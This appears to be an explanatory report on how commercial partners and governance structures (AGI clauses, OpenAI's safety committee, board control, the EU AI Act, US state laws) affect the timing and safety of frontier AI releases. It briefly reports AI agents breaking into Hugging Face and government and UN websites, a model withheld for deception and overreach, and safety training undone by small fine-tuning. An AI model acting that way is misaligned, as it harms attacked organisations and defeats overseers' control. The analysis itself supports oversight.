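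On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it reversed its decision to cut off access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool, renamed Grok Build, gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

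OpenAI's threat won it a better contract if the protections are strict; otherwise, OpenAI gave up its objection in return for something else. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic.

### Bargaining power, rivals and blame

| Case | Who wanted speed | Who wanted delay | Safety work at stake | Evidence |
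|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI's leaders | Some Microsoft executives, for commercial reasons | No particular test known; directors reportedly not told | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | Some of OpenAI's safety staff | Tests for catastrophic risks | Mostly unnamed staff; one confirmed the short schedule |
| Grok 4 on Azure, 2025 | Probably xAI | Microsoft | Red-teaming and limited release | Unnamed sources, partly supported by Microsoft |
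| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Nobody known | Anthropic | Time for defenders to fix software | Anthropic's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Nobody known | OpenAI, perhaps with Microsoft | Limits on access | Announcements by both companies |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Nobody known | OpenAI | Training against deception and overreach | A named OpenAI executive |
| Cursor, 2026 | Cursor and its users | OpenAI, mostly for commercial reasons | Control over how customers used Astra | OpenAI's own account |

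The record only loosely fits the idea that partner pressure is the main cause of hurried releases. If it were, labs should hurry most when they depend on a single partner. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2022 and hurried, but Microsoft's executives were among those who disliked the timing. In September 2026, after the exclusivity had ended, OpenAI had far more freedom and cancelled a model. That difference might reflect its stronger position, or the four years of experience and scandal in between.

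Bargaining power explains the Grok 4 case better. Microsoft could already sell models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, so it lost little by making customers wait for xAI's. A three-month delay to a new OpenAI model would have hurt Microsoft much more, because its own products ran on OpenAI's technology.

Competition could explain both of OpenAI's hurried releases. OpenAI reportedly feared that a competitor would release a chatbot before ChatGPT, and it showed GPT-4o a day before Google's conference. But competition was at least as fierce in 2026. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 just before its own developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been especially welcome. So a rival or a big event can push a lab to hurry, but OpenAI resisted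 that pressure at least once.

The cases differ more clearly in how much blame each company risked. Microsoft slowed its rollout of Grok 4 the same month Grok publicly praised Hitler. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used similar methods on Australian government and United Nations websites. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents that same week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, Digital Trends reports. ChatGPT was almost unknown when OpenAI rushed it out, so few people would have noticed if it had failed.

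Even so, blame may not have caused the caution. A fault in a family of models can produce both a public scandal and bad test results, and a company might react only to the tests. Grok 4 may have done badly in Microsoft's red-teaming for the same reasons that the Grok chatbot had misbehaved on X. A model with alarming test results but no scandal would help separate the two explanations, but outsiders rarely hear about such models.

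Delaying GPT-6.1 was also less disruptive than delaying the Bing chatbot would have been, because OpenAI and Microsoft could both keep selling GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1. In early 2023, Microsoft had no earlier Bing chatbot of comparable quality to keep offering. Companies may find it easier to hold back an update than a first product, regardless of which partner depends on the other.

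### How far seven cases can go

The known disagreement about time in the GPT-4o case took place entirely inside the lab. This comes close to disproving the claim that partners always press and labs always resist, since one well-supported exception would be enough. Seven cases are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

Counting public cases is even less useful because some kinds of cases are more likely to become public than others. Suppose partners press for speed in 80 of 100 launches and urge caution in the other 20. If journalists hear about a tenth of the first group and half of the second, because a cautious partner makes a better story, the public would learn of 8 partners who pressed for speed and 10 who urged caution. Pressure for speed would look less common than caution, although it happens four times as often. The error could just as well run the other way, because lab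 employees who lose an argument with a partner have a reason to talk to reporters.

The cases aren't independent either. OpenAI made the model in five of the seven, and Musk's companies are involved in two. OpenAI might have treated GPT-6.1 differently just because it had learned from GPT-4o, and that would be little evidence about Amazon and Anthropic.

Silence from partners is particularly hard to interpret. Nobody has reported that Microsoft demanded the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, but a lab that needs its partner's next payment may choose an early date without being asked. A cloud company's own files would be better evidence. Microsoft should know, for every model it has listed, the first planned release date, the actual date, and which company asked for any change.

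## Contracts, boards and shareholdings that limit a partner's influence

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit what a large investor can make them do, using contract terms, directors whom the investor doesn't appoint, and shares without votes. These safeguards differ a lot in what they let people stop. For instance, directors who can dismiss a chief executive may still have no way to stop a partner's imminent launch.

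### Ending Microsoft's rights at AGI

When its partnership with Microsoft began in 2019, OpenAI held back artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology it most wanted to build. It announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Its charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later explained that its nonprofit's directors would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and commercial terms excluded AGI.

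If OpenAI had trained a model in 2024 that could do most office jobs, its directors could have declared it AGI. Microsoft would then have kept its rights to GPT-4 but had no right to put the new model into Word.

The clause depended on how capable a model was, not how dangerous it was, so a model that was excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else would have stayed within Microsoft's licence. The clause also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early. Fortune (2025) describes the declaration as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would make it prematurely.

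Microsoft seems to have protected itself against an early end to its rights under the AGI clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by The Information on the companies' undisclosed 2023 agreement. The agreement counted OpenAI as having reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights only once its technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. This definition is sensible protection for an investor, but it is an odd safety rule because a very dangerous model might earn nothing.

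### The expert panel and the April 2026 amendment

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel could prevent OpenAI from using an unjustified declaration to escape its obligations, but it had no power to block a launch and no role until OpenAI declared AGI.

The same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verified AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but it would no longer deny Microsoft the most powerful models.

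Microsoft's rights to models after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails". The two companies have announced no other explicit safety condition on Microsoft's use of later models. They didn't explain what counts as appropriate, who decides, or what happens if Microsoft falls short. The phrase could mean a filter, a joint review or very little. The condition also seems to apply only to models after AGI, so it might not cover a dangerous model just below that level.

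Another term limited what Microsoft could train. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared that AGI had been reached, the models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably wouldn't have constrained Microsoft for a while.

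Under the agreement, Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models OpenAI meant only for research or internal use, until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. So if OpenAI had decided not to release a model, Microsoft might still have been able to get it.

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft published a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, the companies amended the contract to end Microsoft's exclusivity and make OpenAI's revenue-share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion.

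They are probably right about exclusivity and money, because no terms on either would still end if AGI were reached. The panel, the research rights and the guardrails are harder to judge, because OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of these three in its five-point summary of the amendment. The condition on guardrails may still bind Microsoft, or the companies may have dropped it along with the clause that gave it a purpose.

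### Microsoft's veto over helping a safer rival

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. This promise, known as "merge and assist", was a precaution against a race in which each lab cuts its safety work to finish first.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a senior researcher at OpenAI during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to that demand, according to passages from the New Yorker investigation quoted by thezvi. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. Altman denied it existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei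 recalled. Altman doesn't remember the conversation.

Unlike the other clauses, which limit the partner's influence, this one let Microsoft stop OpenAI from keeping a safety promise. Tech Brew describes it as a veto over the promised merger. But OpenAI could still have stopped training a competing model, or lent its researchers to the other lab, without merging. Microsoft could have made that difficult too, because OpenAI depended on its money and computers.

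Amodei's account warrants some caution because he now leads one of OpenAI's main rivals. But the dispute is about a written provision, so the 2019 contract would show whether he was right. Neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions the veto, and it isn't clear whether the veto still exists.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's for-profit company now needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell its main assets or agree to certain other deals that would transfer the business. The nonprofit can therefore veto a bad merger, but OpenAI's "merge and assist" promise requires someone who can make a good one happen, possibly against investors' wishes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to describe how it would carry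 it out.

### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the decision and no warning, so on paper the nonprofit's control had worked as intended. Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least" and thought a director should have contacted him first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

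The directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors, had assembled seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shouldn't run the company. thezvi notes that Sutskever feared Altman and sent the material as disappearing messages. This secrecy probably made the decision harder to defend. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that OpenAI should replace him. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either.

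Brockman decided to leave with Altman, and Nadella feared that employees would follow in large numbers. He told Microsoft's customers that their service would continue. He tried to hire both men, partly to keep them from joining Google or Musk's xAI or starting their own company. Microsoft offered to hire the rest of the staff too. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella testified. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had approved his dismissal resigned.

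OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive but couldn't stop the staff from leaving. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while Microsoft would have had the same researchers and a licence to the existing models. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about his statement in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella answered that he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had imploded.

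Microsoft's offer probably wasn't the only reason the directors gave in. Many employees held shares that would have lost much of their value if OpenAI had collapsed, and some simply wanted Altman back. The directors weren't trying to stop a launch, and nothing in Nadella's testimony suggests that he supported Altman to get models sooner. Still, a board that wanted to delay a model against its chief executive's wishes would face the same threat.

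Nadella then had some influence over the choice of new directors. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, an investor who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. According to GeekWire, Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

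That is true of the board's legal powers. In practice, Nadella's advice was hard to ignore, because OpenAI had just come close to losing its staff to Microsoft. Neither Greene nor Gordon is a director today, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for not choosing them. Nadella's stated objections were commercial, and he didn't mention either candidate's views on safety.

After Altman's return, an investigation into the allegations against him produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. Directors who joined later therefore had to rely on what others told them. Altman told The New Yorker he believed they had all received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

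### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Nadella's testimony became public because Musk sued. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it an estimated $38 million to $44 million, and left in 2018. In 2024 he accused Altman and Brockman of deceiving him about turning a nonprofit into a business. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, and sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft.

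Musk lost because he filed his claims too late. At the trial, one of Microsoft's lawyers had drawn attention to how long Musk stayed silent by asking Nadella whether Musk had got in touch to object to the 2019 partnership, the 2020 licence for GPT-3 or the 2023 investment. Nadella said no each time.

A decision about a deadline doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, let alone whether a model was ready for release. Musk's claims concerned the use of a charity's assets, so the court might not have ruled on any launch even if he had sued in time. The judge also restricted questions about OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because it took place after Musk sued, so OpenAI's current safeguards came up only in passing. The emails and sworn statements are as informative as if he had won.

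### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its four original members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. A committee that includes the chief executive and can only advise is a weak check on him. Altman left the committee that September, and a board resolution gave it authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models.

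The committee's current powers rest partly on promises OpenAI made in October 2025 to keep California and Delaware from opposing its restructuring. The California Attorney General recorded these promises in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. For example, if testers rated a model as acceptable after one hurried week, the committee could still hold it back and ask for another month of testing.

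The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI promised a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings. He must also receive the information its directors regularly get and any other safety information they get.

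Another promise requires the company's directors to consider only its mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. For example, if a three-month delay would cost Microsoft $1 billion, the directors must ignore that loss. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes a similar commitment to Delaware to put public safety before shareholders' interests.

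This rule will be hard to enforce. OpenAI has long argued that it can't pursue its mission without enormous amounts of capital. A director can therefore vote for an early launch on the grounds that the mission needs the revenue, and may sincerely believe it.

The committee does seem to use its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's case that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter reported no resistance. Sworn testimony from the committee's chair is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes releases models later than it first planned. But the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long, so it can't tell whether any of the delays inconvenienced Microsoft.

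Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can find out enough about what happens inside the company. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own oversight staff. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, employees had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI's directors also had difficulty finding out enough about the India test.

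Another weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who wasn't also a director of the company the nonprofit was supposed to supervise. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware required the nonprofit to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board within a year, including the committee's chair.

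In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and the safety committee. He has no vote on the company's board. This arrangement appears to satisfy Delaware. California's memorandum refers to a "current" nonprofit director who will serve only on the nonprofit's board. That could mean someone who was already a director in 2025, though California may well accept Christiano.

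Christiano, who brings expertise to the board, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that AI companies, including OpenAI, aren't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wants outsiders to judge the companies by behaviour they can verify. Publishing the committee's decisions to delay a model, with reasons, would help outsiders do that.

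Other recent appointments give less assurance of independence. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who sit on both boards, each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. Neither has a known connection with a disputed release, but a customer may also want a new model sooner.

The attorneys general can watch for changes to these arrangements. OpenAI has to notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the state has no automatic right to be told when the committee approves a doubtful model. OpenAI must also make its senior people available to meet California's officials every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

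### Shares with and without votes

When the restructuring closed, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was slightly larger than the foundation's 26%. But the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It does this through a special class of shares. Microsoft can complain to the directors or sell its stake, but it can't use its shares to appoint someone who would approve an earlier launch.

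California's memorandum leaves open whether shareholders have a role in removing directors, because it gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint them but doesn't use that word for removal. JD Supra's summary of the Delaware commitments, however, describes both powers as exclusive. Not For Private Gain also calls for OpenAI to confirm that the powers of the foundation and the committee will survive if the company sells shares to the public.

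In September 2023, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust has special shares that let it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and it was designed to elect a majority over time. The trustees don't review individual models. If they thought Anthropic was releasing models too hastily, they would have to elect directors who would slow it down, which takes longer than most launches do.

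Amazon and Google can't elect directors to counter the Trust, because their shares carry no votes. However, the 2023 design allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, and the required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. This requirement protects the Trust much better if Amazon's and Google's shares don't count towards the majority.

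An investor without votes can still have other forms of leverage. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023, but it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff after the board fired Sam Altman. Amazon and Google, which have no votes at Anthropic, could do the same with Anthropic's staff in a similar crisis.

### Whether any of this could have stopped Microsoft

Some of these safeguards already existed when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022 and launched Bing Chat in February 2023. Others came later, and the last column of the table is written as if they had already been in force.

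| Safeguard | What it lets someone stop | Whom it binds | Effect on the India test and Bing launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AGI clause | Microsoft's use of a model that counts as AGI | Microsoft | None, because OpenAI hadn't declared GPT-4 to be AGI |
| Expert panel | An unjustified declaration of AGI | Mainly OpenAI | None |
| "Appropriate safety guardrails" | Perhaps unsafe use of models after AGI | Microsoft | None, because GPT-4 came too early |
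| Nonprofit control of the board | A chief executive or director staying in office | OpenAI | Indirect at most, and only if the directors knew in time |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's release of a model | OpenAI | Possible, but only before Microsoft had the model |
| A trust like Anthropic's | Investors choosing most directors | The lab and its shareholders | Indirect at most |

The committee would have had the best chance. With today's powers, it could have insisted on more safety training before OpenAI shared the model with Microsoft. This assumes that the committee's right to approve actions "relating to safety and security" covers giving a model to a partner. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets that phrase.

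The committee could have halted OpenAI's own release of GPT-4, but it would have been too late to keep the model from Microsoft, which was already running Bing on an early version.

Refusing to hand over a model might also break OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The memorandum binds only OpenAI and the California Attorney General. OpenAI's directors could therefore have to decide purely on safety under the memorandum while having to give Microsoft a copy of the model under the contract. Neither company has explained which obligation would come first.

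The companies could avoid this conflict by adding a licence term that forbids Microsoft to offer a model to the public while OpenAI's committee has halted it. If they already have such a term, they haven't announced it. Microsoft could reasonably object that OpenAI might cite safety to withhold a model during a commercial dispute, much as Microsoft once feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The term would be harder to abuse if every halt also applied to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, because OpenAI would then lose sales too.

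## What the law asks of the lab and of the partner

A contract between a lab and its partner protects the public only if one of them is willing to enforce it, whereas a regulator can act even when neither company wants to. The EU and three American states now have safety laws for the most powerful AI models. Most of the duties in these laws fall on the company that trained the model, and its partner can have far fewer even if the partner chooses the release date.

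### The provider under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats a model separately from the product built on it. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. Its provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks earlier, explain whom the duties cover.

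If OpenAI trains a model and Microsoft builds it into a search engine for Europeans, OpenAI is responsible for the model and Microsoft for the search engine, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. This is true even if OpenAI gave Microsoft the model in the United States, because the model reaches the EU inside Microsoft's product. But if a developer has explicitly excluded use of its model in the EU and a partner releases it there anyway, the partner becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

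A provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The Act's list of required information includes the intended tasks, the acceptable uses and how to integrate the model. The results of adversarial tests belong in a separate file for the authorities. OpenAI could therefore supply everything on the list without sharing those results, although it would presumably have to disclose any serious fault it knew about as a limitation of the model.

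Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission counts risks to safety and loss of control over the model as systemic risks. The provider must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

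Microsoft's duties for the search engine would be lighter. Under the AI Act, it would have to tell users they were talking to an AI. The Act places demanding rules on the product itself only for certain uses, such as screening job applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act also covers Bing and requires very large search engines to assess the risks of major new features before launch. A smaller partner with an ordinary chatbot doesn't have that duty.

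### When a partner that modifies a model becomes a provider

Under the Commission's test, a partner that retrains a model becomes a provider too if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If a lab used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, a partner could use up to 10^25 to change it without becoming a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that fixed thresholds apply when the partner can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. These thresholds are a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

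Few partners will come close to modifying a model enough to become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, and it limits the modifier's duties even then. The Commission wanted to encourage innovation, and a small company that teaches a model the vocabulary of insurance claims shouldn't have to document the whole model again.

But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. In the experiment with Llama 3, training on 100 harmless examples undid much of the model's safety training. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). If each example had 200 tokens and the researchers trained on them ten times, the retraining used 200,000 tokens. For a model of a given size, training takes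 computing power roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the threshold is about 25 million times what this retraining would have used.

The Commission has some discretion in such a case because the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small retraining that removed a model's refusals could arguably meet that test, but a partner that had relied on the Commission's published figure would have a strong defence.

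### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Labs can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it sets out in advance which risks it will accept, tests each model against those limits, and doesn't go ahead if the risks are unacceptable. The company normally sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model by release, and must often bring in outside evaluators.

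OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all signed. But Microsoft's signature covers only models for which it is the provider, so it doesn't commit Microsoft to testing OpenAI's models before putting them in a product.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to reduce the risks or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers apply to the provider, but an order to withdraw a model would also affect every partner that sells it in the EU.

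### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws resemble one another because New York and Illinois built on California's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Whom it covers | Whoever trained a frontier model or began to | Whoever has trained a frontier model | Whoever trains a frontier model |
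| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified model | Much the same | Much the same |
| Who receives reports of serious incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

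A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The full duties, including the safety framework, apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law took effect three months after the governor signed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

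Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor could therefore check whether a lab followed its own framework before handing a model to a partner. But the act gives the auditor no clear right to the partner's files, which would show what the partner did next.

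A company that only hosts someone else's model isn't a frontier developer in any of these states. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the definition, which covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate AI deployers as a separate class.

A partner that retrains a model is harder to classify. California and New York count both the original training and later fine-tuning towards the 10^26-operation threshold. A lab could argue that a partner that retrains its model has therefore trained a frontier model. The partner could answer that it supplied only a tiny part of the computing power, and that the law is aimed at companies that supply most of it. New York's new office can make rules, so it could settle the question there.

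Large partners also train their own models. If one of Microsoft's models passes the threshold, Microsoft becomes a frontier developer and needs a safety framework. The reporting duty might then extend to an OpenAI model that Microsoft deploys or substantially modifies, since the duty applies to a frontier developer that deploys "a new frontier model" and isn't expressly limited to the developer's own models. Microsoft could reasonably object that this would make two companies report on the same model.

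The federal government may still override these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't itself repeal any state law. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act" that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. Virginia has asked its officials to study a similar system.

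### What competition regulators found

Safety laws do not regulate the partnership itself, but competition regulators have examined how much power it gives the partner. That power can affect whether a lab can carry out its safety duties when the partner disagrees.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Altman's dismissal and return. British merger law distinguishes three levels of influence over a company: material influence over its policy, control of that policy in practice, and full legal control. The CMA can review a deal that moves the company gaining influence from one level up to the next. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to exert material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which OpenAI at first denied.

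The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Computing power was one of the main sources of that influence and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed a collaboration with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, but it didn't go ahead. OpenAI still made a deal with Apple and found new investors. The CMA also judged that Microsoft influenced Altman's return but did not drive it.

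This is stronger evidence than most of the press coverage because the CMA read internal documents from both companies, though the public version omits many of the details. The CMA assessed the partnership as it stood in March 2025, after Microsoft had relaxed its exclusive right to supply computing power, and gave that change particular weight. Its conclusion that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence about late 2022, when Microsoft ran the Indian test and was preparing Bing Chat.

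Safety played almost no part in the CMA's decision. It appears in OpenAI's argument that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. That could be true even if Microsoft decided when to put a finished model into Bing. The legal test concerns a company's behaviour in the market, so the CMA had no reason to ask who could stop an unsafe release. Because it found no change of control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership or attach conditions to it, though it stressed that this finding didn't rule out competition concerns.

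The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They had access to internal documents up to September 2024 and described the contracts, often without naming the companies. The partners had various rights to be consulted, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice could help a partner prepare its own safety tests, or give it time to argue for an earlier launch.

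One contract effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. A cautious lab might want to offer a model only through its own service for the first month, while it watches how people misuse it and improves its filters. Under this contract, it would have to launch on the partner's cloud at the same time or make everyone wait. The clause can also delay a release if the partner isn't ready.

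The FTC also found that some partners had access to the labs' methods for developing, testing and deploying models. In at least one partnership, employees could work inside the other company, and one participant called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Such access could help a partner repeat a lab's safety tests on its own version of a model, but the FTC's staff were more concerned that partners would use it to build competing products. They also warned that spending commitments, exclusivity and specialised chips could make it hard for a lab to leave the partnership.

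Like the CMA, the FTC's staff didn't assess whether these terms affected safety. Their report makes no finding that anyone broke the law, and the companies have since changed the deals it describes. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considers the report's significance uncertain because the FTC's priorities have shifted under Trump.

Competition law could complicate a joint safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI sell rival products, and the FTC's staff list closer coordination of partners' products among the factors that could affect competition. A joint board that delays both companies' chatbots coordinates them in this sense. The companies would be wise to record the safety reasons for each delay and keep prices and sales plans out of the meetings.

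### An early release in one country

Suppose a lab in San Francisco has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and gives its partner an early copy to build into a search engine. Each company has revenue above $500 million, and their contract requires a joint review before any public use. The partner hosts the copy itself and, without telling the lab, connects it to the search engine for users in one country. The review never takes place.

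| Where the users are | What the lab must do | What the partner must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Meet the EU's duties for a model with systemic risk | Meet the duties for the product, and for the model too if the lab had excluded EU use | The lab answers for a release it didn't choose |
| Illinois, in 2027 | Publish a framework, and a report when it deploys the model | Nothing as a mere host | The partner's users may get the model before the report exists |
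| India | Perhaps publish a report in California when it hands over the model | Nothing under these four laws | Nobody has to tell the users or an Indian regulator |

In Ireland, the partner can't avoid the AI Act by calling the release a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The lab would probably be the provider, because its contract requires a review but doesn't exclude the EU. The lab could improve its position by forbidding any use in the EU until the review is complete. If the partner then released the model early, the partner would arguably become the provider and be responsible for the evaluations.

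California's *SB 53* (2025) may apply before the partner has any users. It treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party to use, modify or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The lab in the example gave its partner a copy to build a product, so the lab may have had to publish a report at the handover. The lab would probably argue that the early copy was for evaluation. If that is right, no report is due until the lab deploys the model, and the partner can release it before then.

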